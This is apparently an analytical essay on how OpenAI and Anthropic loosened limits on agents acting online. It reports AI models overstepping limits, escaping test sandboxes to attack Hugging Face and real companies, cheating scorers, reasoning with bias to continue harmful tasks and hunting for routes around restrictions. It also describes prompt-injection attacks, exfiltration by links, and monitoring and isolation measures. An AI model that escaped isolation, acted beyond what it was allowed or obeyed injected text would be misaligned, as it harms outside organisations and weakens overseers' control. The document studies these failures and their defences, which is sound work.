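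The limit on code was stricter. The interpreter let the model write and run Python programs inside a sandbox, and a firewall blocked those programs from the internet. A faulty or malicious program therefore could not attack another computer, download more software or send the user's uploaded files to a stranger. OpenAI conceded that this made the sandbox less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff". The word "initial" suggests that the company already expected to loosen the limit.

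Other companies' plugins could act, so ChatGPT as a whole was never read-only. The browser could not order groceries, for example, but the Instacart plugin connected the model to the company's own software. OpenAI described such plugins as a safety-first way to connect models to the outside world, which is reasonable because each company specified the requests its plugin would accept and the model could make no others. Even so, testers OpenAI had asked to attack the system found that, without safeguards, they could use plugins to send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. They also managed prompt injection, in which someone hides text in a web page or file and the model treats it as an instruction.

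### From reading pages to acting on them

In May 2023 OpenAI offered browsing and more than 70 plugins to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who could enable them in their settings, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything*. It withdrew browsing that summer. *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported the company's explanation that the feature had been bypassing paywalls and privacy settings. By the start of October browsing was back for paying customers, and OpenAI promised to extend it to everyone soon. The GET rule could not have prevented this problem, since reading a paywalled page requires only a GET request.

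The plugins from other companies did badly. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly said plugins had not yet found product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day, but none of the outside plugins had become a habit for him. He quoted a remark that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on the website. OpenAI later dropped plugins. This affected safety because when the company returned to models that act, it had them click through ordinary websites, which nobody had restricted to a short list of permitted requests.

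OpenAI released that product, Operator, in January 2025, three months after Anthropic gave its Claude models the ability to control a computer. Operator ended the GET rule after 22 months. It worked in a visual browser on a remote machine, where the model looked at the page and clicked and typed as a person would. When it clicked a "Buy" button, the browser sent whatever request the shop's website called for.

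ChatGPT agent followed on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with a tool for long research tasks, a terminal for running code, and connections to accounts such as the user's Google Drive. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. It listed the safeguards that now stood where the GET rule had been:

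- The model asks the user to confirm before it does something with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase.
- In "Watch Mode", which comes on when the agent is logged into something like an email or bank account, the agent stops if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.
- Monitors and filters look for known kinds of prompt injection.
- ChatGPT's memory stays off, so that an attacker cannot use the agent to extract it.

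In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considered an underestimate. For the most serious actions, such as financial transactions, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%. But the agent refused 89% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse outright, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the most recent version of Operator.

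Even where the numbers are better, the new protection is of a weaker kind than the one it replaced. The 2023 browser could not submit a form, whatever the model tried to do, because the software had no means of sending one. The 2025 agent asks before it submits a form because OpenAI trained it to, so an attacker who can manipulate the model may be able to stop it from asking. Watch Mode is closer to the old kind of limit because ordinary software pauses the agent, but it depends on the user paying attention. OpenAI said it might revisit Watch Mode, the memory restriction and the limits on the terminal.

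In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent potentially had access to every site where the user was logged in, unless the user chose a logged-out mode that gave it none of their account credentials. Willison (2025) complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that the launch announcement contained little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to the July document. Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, then published a longer account of the defences. Fortune (2025) reported that people had already demonstrated attacks, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions behind buttons on a web page.

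Atlas lasted less than ten months. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would close on 9 August 2026 as the company cut side projects. The closure was not a return to read-only browsing, because OpenAI moved the agent features into ChatGPT's desktop app and an extension for Google's Chrome browser (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (Bonifacic, 2026) called the closure a change of strategy. In late September, OpenAI added always-on agents called "dots" to the list of products covered by its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

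### Eighteen days without the internet

The limit on internet access for code lasted longer in ChatGPT. By July 2025 OpenAI had relaxed it slightly for ChatGPT agent, whose terminal could make GET requests to download images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. Programs in the terminal still could not access the web freely or send data by POST.

OpenAI removed the limit much faster in a separate product, Codex. Codex is an agent that works on a copy of a customer's code on OpenAI's computers. It edits files, runs tests and returns a list of changes for the customer to approve. When Codex launched on 16 May 2025, each task ran in its own sandbox. The sandbox had internet access while it fetched the code and installed the necessary software, but OpenAI cut the connection before the model took control.

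OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explained in detail what this was meant to prevent. The company had identified four risks specific to Codex, and it listed the missing connection as a safeguard against three of them:

- A user might ask for something harmful. Without a connection, Codex could not break into other computers or flood a website with traffic.
- Codex might make a mistake. Offline, it could not accidentally wipe a remote database.
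- Somebody might attack it with prompt injection. Codex would not meet hostile web pages while it worked, and if hostile text was already in the customer's code, the model had no way to send the code out.

The fourth risk, that Codex would claim to have finished work it had not done, has nothing to do with the internet.

The third case shows why an engineer would want both a model trained to ignore prompt injections and a sandbox. In OpenAI's test, Codex ignored 98% of the injections. For the other 2%, the sandbox still prevented the model from sending anything to the attacker.

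On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, which they previously could not do. Altman announced the change, saying that "there are complex tradeoffs; people should read about the risks carefully" (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). On the same day, OpenAI made Codex available to many more people by offering it to subscribers paying $20 a month, not only to those on the more expensive Pro plan.

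The new arrangement kept much of the old protection. Internet access is off unless the user turns it on, and *Agent internet access*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, still listed this as the default in May 2026. A user who turns it on can write a list of permitted websites, start from a list that OpenAI supplies, or allow the whole internet. The user can also restrict Codex to GET and two similar kinds of request, a limit similar to the rule for the 2023 browser.

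In the guide's example of an attack, a customer asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The bug report includes a command and a request to run it, supposedly to reproduce the bug, but the command sends the customer's latest change to a stranger's server. Either of the optional restrictions would stop this attack, since the command uses POST and the server is not on OpenAI's list, but a customer who had allowed everything would leak the change. Willison thought OpenAI's approach was sensible but pointed out that any of the 71 domains on the supplied list might offer a way to get data out. The list includes GitHub, where anyone can open an account.

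OpenAI had a practical reason to relax the rule, because programmers constantly download software packages and consult documentation. But it is hard to see what the company could have learned about the risks in 18 days, and Karnofsky had wanted the evidence to come before such a change. OpenAI's warning described the same dangers as the May document, so the company still considered the risk real and was letting customers choose whether to take it.

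### How prompt injection works

Ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, so a browser can display the words "delete all files" without deleting anything. A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and any of them can affect what it does next. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune in December 2025 that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Developers can train a model to disregard instructions in web pages, which helps, but the model may still follow them because training creates a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule.

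OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company found in its own testing. An attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the Atlas agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While going through the inbox, the agent reads the attacker's email, mistakes the hidden instructions for genuine ones, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

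OpenAI found this attack with a language model it had trained as an attacker. That model proposes hostile text, a simulator shows how the target agent would respond, and the attacker revises the text and tries again. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In a later experiment, OpenAI compared an attacker of this kind, GPT-Red, with human experts. Against GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. Testing with human attackers alone may therefore make an agent look much safer than it is.

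An agent can leak data by opening a link, without submitting a form. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) described an attack that works with a plain GET request. The attacker writes text instructing the model to open an address on the attacker's site, with private data such as the user's email address added to the end. The site logs every address requested, so the attacker can read the data in the log. This is one of the risks that the 2023 browser rule reduced but did not eliminate.

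OpenAI responded by having agents automatically open only addresses that a separate program had already found on the public web, because such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning. OpenAI had rejected a simple list of trusted sites, partly because trusted sites can redirect visitors to other sites. It also argued that frequent warnings "can train people to click through prompts without thinking". That is a fair point, but it applies equally to the confirmation requests its agents depend on.

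### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI's published tests show a large improvement between July 2025 and September 2026, although they do not all measure the same thing. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, supplied the attacks in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Distracting or hostile instructions on pages in the visual browser | 5% |
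| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Attempts to steal data already in the conversation | 22% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Attempts to make the agent fetch private data and then leak it | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | GPT-Red's attacks through outside content, average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The same type of test | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
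| GPT-6 Astra | The same Gray Swan attacks | 8.5% |

The 2025 figures are for the model without the monitors and confirmation requests around it. ChatGPT agent had more access to private data than Operator but did slightly worse than Operator's latest version on the two tests of resistance to data theft. That version of Operator had let through 20% and 25% of attempts.

OpenAI measured the large fall from 3.77% to 0.21% using GPT-Red, whose attacks were also part of Astra's training. The Gray Swan result is therefore better evidence about attackers whom OpenAI does not control. Gray Swan chose its attacks from competitions held in early 2026 and tested agents that wrote code, used software tools or operated a computer. The attacks aimed to steal or destroy data, take over systems or move money without permission. The 8.5% is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario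 would succeed, averaged over different kinds of harmful behaviour. It covers more than browsing, and because the competitions took place months before Astra's release, it does not measure how often people could succeed after practising on Astra.

Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported figures Anthropic published in February 2026 for one type of agent, in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Even at the 0.21% rate in OpenAI's own test, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 0.88). Putting hostile text on a popular web page costs almost nothing, and every agent that reads the page is another attempt.

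These percentages do not measure the probability that a given user will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out about the August figures. That probability depends on how many people are attempting attacks and what the agent has permission to do. In one live trial, GPT-Red got an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. The same weakness would do more harm in an agent with access to an email account. OpenAI has described a real attack from 2025, reported by outside researchers, that targeted users who asked ChatGPT to research their emails about a new employee. The attack worked half the time in testing.

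Agents can also do damage without being attacked. OpenAI tested Astra in imitation workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where a careless agent might spend money or share a file by mistake. Without written rules on when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the rules, which users get by default, the rates fell to 3.0% and 8.0%. The rules did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without them and 4.5% with them.

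In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible, to check confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as asking it to read their email and do whatever is needed. Users who follow this advice lose some of the convenience they wanted from an agent.

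### The 2022 predictions in hindsight

Habryka was right about the direction. Within three years of his criticism, OpenAI was selling a model that acted on live websites, and it had named WebGPT as an inspiration for ChatGPT's browser. Whether WebGPT caused much of this is less clear. OpenAI also named similar work by other companies. Researchers at Facebook had published a model that could use a search engine six months before WebGPT, although it only received search results and did not choose links to follow. Customers wanted web access as soon as they had ChatGPT. Christiano had said that products that earn money and attract investment do far more to speed up AI than research like WebGPT, and the plugins episode fits that view.

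Hilton and Christiano's claim that early failures would teach people something also has support. OpenAI learned about prompt injection from its testers before it released plugins, and later built an automated attacker that made its models much more resistant to such attacks. But Hilton and Christiano were defending research on a weak model that could do little harm, whereas much of the learning about agents took place after customers had connected their email and files. OpenAI added defences in response to what it learned, but it kept expanding what the agents could do while the attacks still worked.

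Codex is the best test of Hilton's second step, the claim that only a very tight box is worth having. Its ordinary sandbox protected against outsiders, because a model tricked into leaking data could not send it without an internet connection. The two sides in 2022 were arguing mainly about a different danger, a model with bad goals of its own. Hilton's reasoning holds up better there, since in 2026 some capable models found ways out of test environments that were supposed to isolate them.

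Christiano's main argument, however, was that giving a model more access could let developers avoid having to make it more intelligent. OpenAI increased both access and intelligence. GPT-6 Astra can browse, run code and act in its users' accounts, and it is also the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as "Critical".

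## Testing models without internet access: the failures of 2026

By 2026, customers could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents on the open web, but both companies still tried to keep many of the models they were testing off it. This mattered most in tests of hacking ability. To measure a model's full ability, testers switch off the classifiers that would stop a customer from using it to attack a computer, then tell it to attack one. Isolation alone therefore has to prevent harm that several safeguards prevent together in a product. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that testing without the usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

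Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic has run such tests since February 2025, mostly without an internet connection. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and nine days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its supposedly offline environments had always had internet access.

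### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left an isolated environment during a hacking test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion five days earlier, before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

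OpenAI isolated the models from the internet but let them use an internal service that fetched packages from it, because models often need to install software. The models found previously unknown flaws in that service and got online through it. OpenAI had handled software installation more cautiously in the first version of Codex, which went offline before the model started work.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

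Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve as set. They had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating but believed that the automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The investigators looked mostly at one week in July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They wrote that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

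OpenAI had warnings before its security alert on 19 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), agents in training had reached the internet through the same service in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. The people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not understand what the outage meant. They had the service rebuilt by 8 July and restarted the tests, and agents were back online that day.

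OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

Another OpenAI model, built for long tasks, had also shown the problem. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that when this model met a restriction during internal use, it kept looking for a way round it, where earlier models had tended to stop. In one case it took about an hour to find a weakness that let it post its work on a public website. OpenAI withdrew the model and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions. It then restored limited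 access several weeks before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so this was not part of its response to that attack. OpenAI had known for some time that a capable model might treat a sandbox as an obstacle. Five years earlier, it had written about WebGPT's training on the web that such risks would grow with capability.

### Anthropic's 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got online. On 30 July it reported three incidents, across six runs, in which its models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Each time, the model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

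Anthropic described how each model behaved once there were signs that its target was real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Early in the run it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
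- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped without being told to.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" but warned against concluding much from three incidents. It attributed the failures mainly to the test set-up and thought the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they encountered was simulated.

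Six weeks later Anthropic retracted much of this. Its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence they saw. In most of these reruns the research model carried on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real had little effect, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Opus 4.7 was easier to influence, and went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

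Anthropic now thought the models had reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been recklessly willing to cause harm to finish a task. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still too high for the models' behavior to replace a sealed environment as a safeguard.

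The September report also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's first search had missed it. A much wider search, covering about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had been questioning Anthropic about the incidents. His office complained in a letter that the earliest of the original three had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Both points are fair, since Anthropic started looking only after a competitor had disclosed a similar failure. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

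### Whether commercial pressure explains the failures

Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments. It said that neither company knew about the connection and that either could have found it by checking the environment beforehand or reading the logs more thoroughly. OpenAI's and Meta's models reached the internet the same way, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that they had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models offline during testing was a matter of "basic control measures".

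Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, concentrated on the clash of names. Irregular blamed human oversight, but also noted that the real company's web address was not widely known and that new addresses appear all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that these were different explanations and only one could be the real cause.

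Commercial pressure explains this case much less well than it explains the changes to OpenAI's browser and Codex. Customers wanted those products to do more. Anthropic had not decided to relax the limit here, because the test environment was connected to the internet by accident. Nobody had asked for the connection, and Anthropic had nothing to gain from it.

The British government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, had a similar failure in late July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by using fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused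 the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

UK AISI counted 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It admitted that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The same explanation fits OpenAI's package service, which had presumably seemed safe enough when the models using it were worse at finding flaws.

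Haste may still have contributed to the failures. Irregular wrote that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests involving thousands of simulations. It did not explain the short deadlines, but the tests take place before a release, and a developer racing its competitors has an obvious reason to want the results quickly. A tester with so little time is less likely to check every connection. This is an inference, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular blamed a deadline.

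### Tighter isolation and paused training

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company's own tests and those run by outside partners had resumed under new rules. Test environments have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before every test. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. On Anthropic's own systems, a classifier now watches for models that probe the boundary or unexpectedly get online. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.

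Under another rule, testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a model that discovers the old statement is false may draw odd conclusions about everything else it sees.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, while the company investigated whether training that rewarded cheating had contributed to the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported alongside the pauses that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That move was not a response to the incidents, as it began in early April, more than three months before the disclosures. The timing is rather awkward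 for Anthropic, because the company had put other work aside to improve its security and still, by its own admission, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found that Astra, then unreleased, presented a "Critical" hacking risk, a level at which its own rules required it to pause development.

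Some of the restrictions outlasted the pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company acknowledged that these measures had caused significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI did not apply the same isolation to the agents it sold.

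There is less independent evidence about Anthropic's incidents than about OpenAI's. By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement giving METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR had apparently published no findings from this work by early December. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was separate and relied solely on a report Anthropic had written.

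### When testers wrongly believe a limit is in place

In Anthropic's tests, nothing enforced the ban on internet access. It was only written in the prompt, and two companies wrongly assumed that the models were isolated. This assumption was arguably more dangerous than having no limit, because Anthropic relied on it when it ran the models without their usual classifiers. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported. The sentence in the prompt also gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the test.

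The British institute, by contrast, knew that its agents were online. Its general security monitoring, which was not designed to detect this kind of behaviour, picked up suspicious traffic three days after the bad behaviour began, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute may have been lucky, but it found the problem without being prompted by another organisation's disclosure.

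OpenAI's failure is harder to fix than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had isolated its models and tested that isolation. Models this capable needed stricter isolation. Jacob Hilton's 2022 objection that such isolation hinders research too much looks weaker after an incident that itself halted training. Anthropic would not have needed especially strict isolation, since it believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if someone had closed the internet connection as intended.

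## From answering to acting without asking: Claude's computer use and coding agents

A company can keep a model offline while testing it, but customers buy an agent to work with their files, programs and accounts, so Anthropic protected them with other limits. Its early Claude chatbot gave answers but took no actions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a Claude model that could operate a computer. Its coding agent later asked the user to approve each command, but in August 2026 Anthropic made approval by a second model, instead of the user, the default on most of its plans.

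### A chatbot without the web

The Claude 3 models, which Anthropic released in March 2024, answered from their training and from whatever the user gave them. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, they did not search the web, could not open links or remember earlier conversations, and had no data later than mid-2023. But Anthropic had trained them thoroughly to use search tools in case a customer connected one, so the lack of web search was a limit of Anthropic's own chatbot rather than of the models.

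Claude's earlier lack of web search was probably not a safety limit. A TechCrunch report, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Anthropic adds web search to its Claude chatbot*, recalled the company's earlier argument that Claude was "designed to be self-contained". That phrase suggests a deliberate choice but doesn't identify a danger it was meant to prevent. The lack of web search is best treated as a product default that gave some protection.

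Anthropic added web search to Claude for paying customers in the United States on 20 March 2025 and extended it to all plans worldwide on 27 May (Anthropic, *Claude can now search the web*, 2025). Users turned it on in their settings. A TechCrunch reporter had "no doubt" that competition played a part, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic just gave Claude a superpower* described search as one of the features users had requested most. Willison (2025), in *Claude can now search the web*, called it "sorely needed". ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok could already search, which had been one of his main remaining reasons to keep using them.

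By then, developers had been able to let Claude operate a whole computer, web browser included, for five months.

### Operating a desktop

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could use a computer much as a person does. A program sent the model a screenshot. The model calculated how many pixels the cursor had to move to reach a button or text box, then output a command to move, click or type. The program carried out the command and sent another screenshot. Developers had previously built special tools for models to use, but this model could in principle use any program displayed on a screen.

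Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company trained Claude to use computers with a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor. It kept the model off the internet during training "for safety reasons". Claude learned to use other software faster than the researchers had expected, and it corrected itself and tried again when it met obstacles.

Keeping the model offline during training avoided the accidents OpenAI had worried about with WebGPT, but developers in the public beta could run Claude on a computer with full internet access. Anthropic warned them that text on the screen might contain prompt injections.

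Anthropic replaced the internet limit with advice for those developers. In a passage Willison quoted at the time, it recommended limiting Claude to the websites a task required. It also recommended limiting access to sensitive data, using a separate virtual machine, and keeping a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. Anthropic ran classifiers to detect misuse and, with US elections approaching, steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web addresses and using government websites.

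The model was not very good at using computers. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, it completed 14.9% of the tasks, while the next-best model of its kind completed 7.7% and people generally score 70–75%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. During another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

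### The case for an early release

Anthropic argued that Claude's weakness was a reason to release the feature. Its reasoning relied on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. In outline, the argument was:

1. Computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so the danger depends on those skills.
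2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only AI Safety Level 2, the safeguards Anthropic already had in place.
3. Future models may need Level 3 or 4 because they present catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse.
4. It is therefore probably better to add computer use now and start dealing with the problems than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model.

Jacob Hilton had defended WebGPT in 2022 on similar grounds. The last step of the argument is weak because it compares adding computer use early with adding it late and leaves out the option of not adding it. Anyone who thought dangerous models should only give advice, as Karnofsky had proposed for powerful AI in general, would reject the choice between early and late. The argument also has no stopping point, because at any time the current model is likely to be less dangerous than its successors. Anthropic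 did not name a result that would lead it to withdraw the feature.

Claude's skill grew quickly, as Anthropic had predicted. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 86.0% in August 2026, above the usual range for people. This score is not strictly comparable with the earlier 14.9% because XLANG Lab, which developed the test, fixed more than 300 problems in it in 2025, but those fixes cannot plausibly account for most of the rise. The lab has since produced a harder test, whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

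Anthropic also made progress on prompt injection, the problem it had singled out in 2024. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company it had hired, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several recent Claude models. On average, 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran without permission checks. That is good evidence for the early release, but Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so attackers who could practise on the newer models would probably do better.

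Resistance to attack did not rise with every increase in capability, however. Anthropic launched Fable 5 as the most capable model it had made generally available. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that they resisted attacks on agents about as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did. Their scores on the computer-use safety tests fell between those of the two earlier models.

The early release was probably less useful for learning about a different danger, a model that goes too far to finish its task. A model that fails 85% of its desktop tasks gives researchers few chances to see how a highly capable one will behave when something blocks its way. In 2024 Anthropic described Claude's habit of retrying after obstacles as an encouraging sign. In 2026, after the break-ins during its hacking tests, Anthropic concluded that its models had been recklessly willing to cause harm to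 finish a task.

### How permission prompts work

Claude Code is an agent that runs in a programmer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. Originally, the software around the model would by default show the user each proposed command or file change and wait for an answer before proceeding. This is a stronger limit than the confirmations in OpenAI's browsing agents, which depend on the model having learned to ask.

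The arrangement is close to Karnofsky's tool, since a person reviews each action before it happens. But Karnofsky wanted the tool to show the likely effects of its proposal and the other good options, while a permission prompt may show little more than a command. For instance, one command in the programming tool Git discards every change the programmer has not yet saved to the project's history. Somebody who does not know this can read the prompt carefully, approve it, and lose that work.

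Users can avoid the prompts by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule that always allows certain commands. They can also run commands in a sandbox, which is safer but takes work to set up and stops isolating the agent once a task needs the network. An option called "dangerously skip permissions" switches off all the prompts.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with no prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules allowing some commands, and many of those rules allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that permits every Python program also permits one that deletes the user's files.

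Users who did see prompts approved 97% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The number is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. It is more telling when compared with the plans Claude presented for approval, 39% of which users rejected. Users push back much more often when they are judging a whole approach, which they can understand and have opinions about.

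### How long the agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people let Claude Code act without asking more often as they gain experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action automatically approved about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

Claude works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. They became somewhat shorter afterwards, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users were less adventurous.

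The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concluded that capability was not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and changes to the product probably contributed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly argues that developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, rather than treating it as an inevitable result of capability. Default settings are one way to make that choice.

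Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company used this finding to argue against laws requiring a person to approve every action, which it said would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

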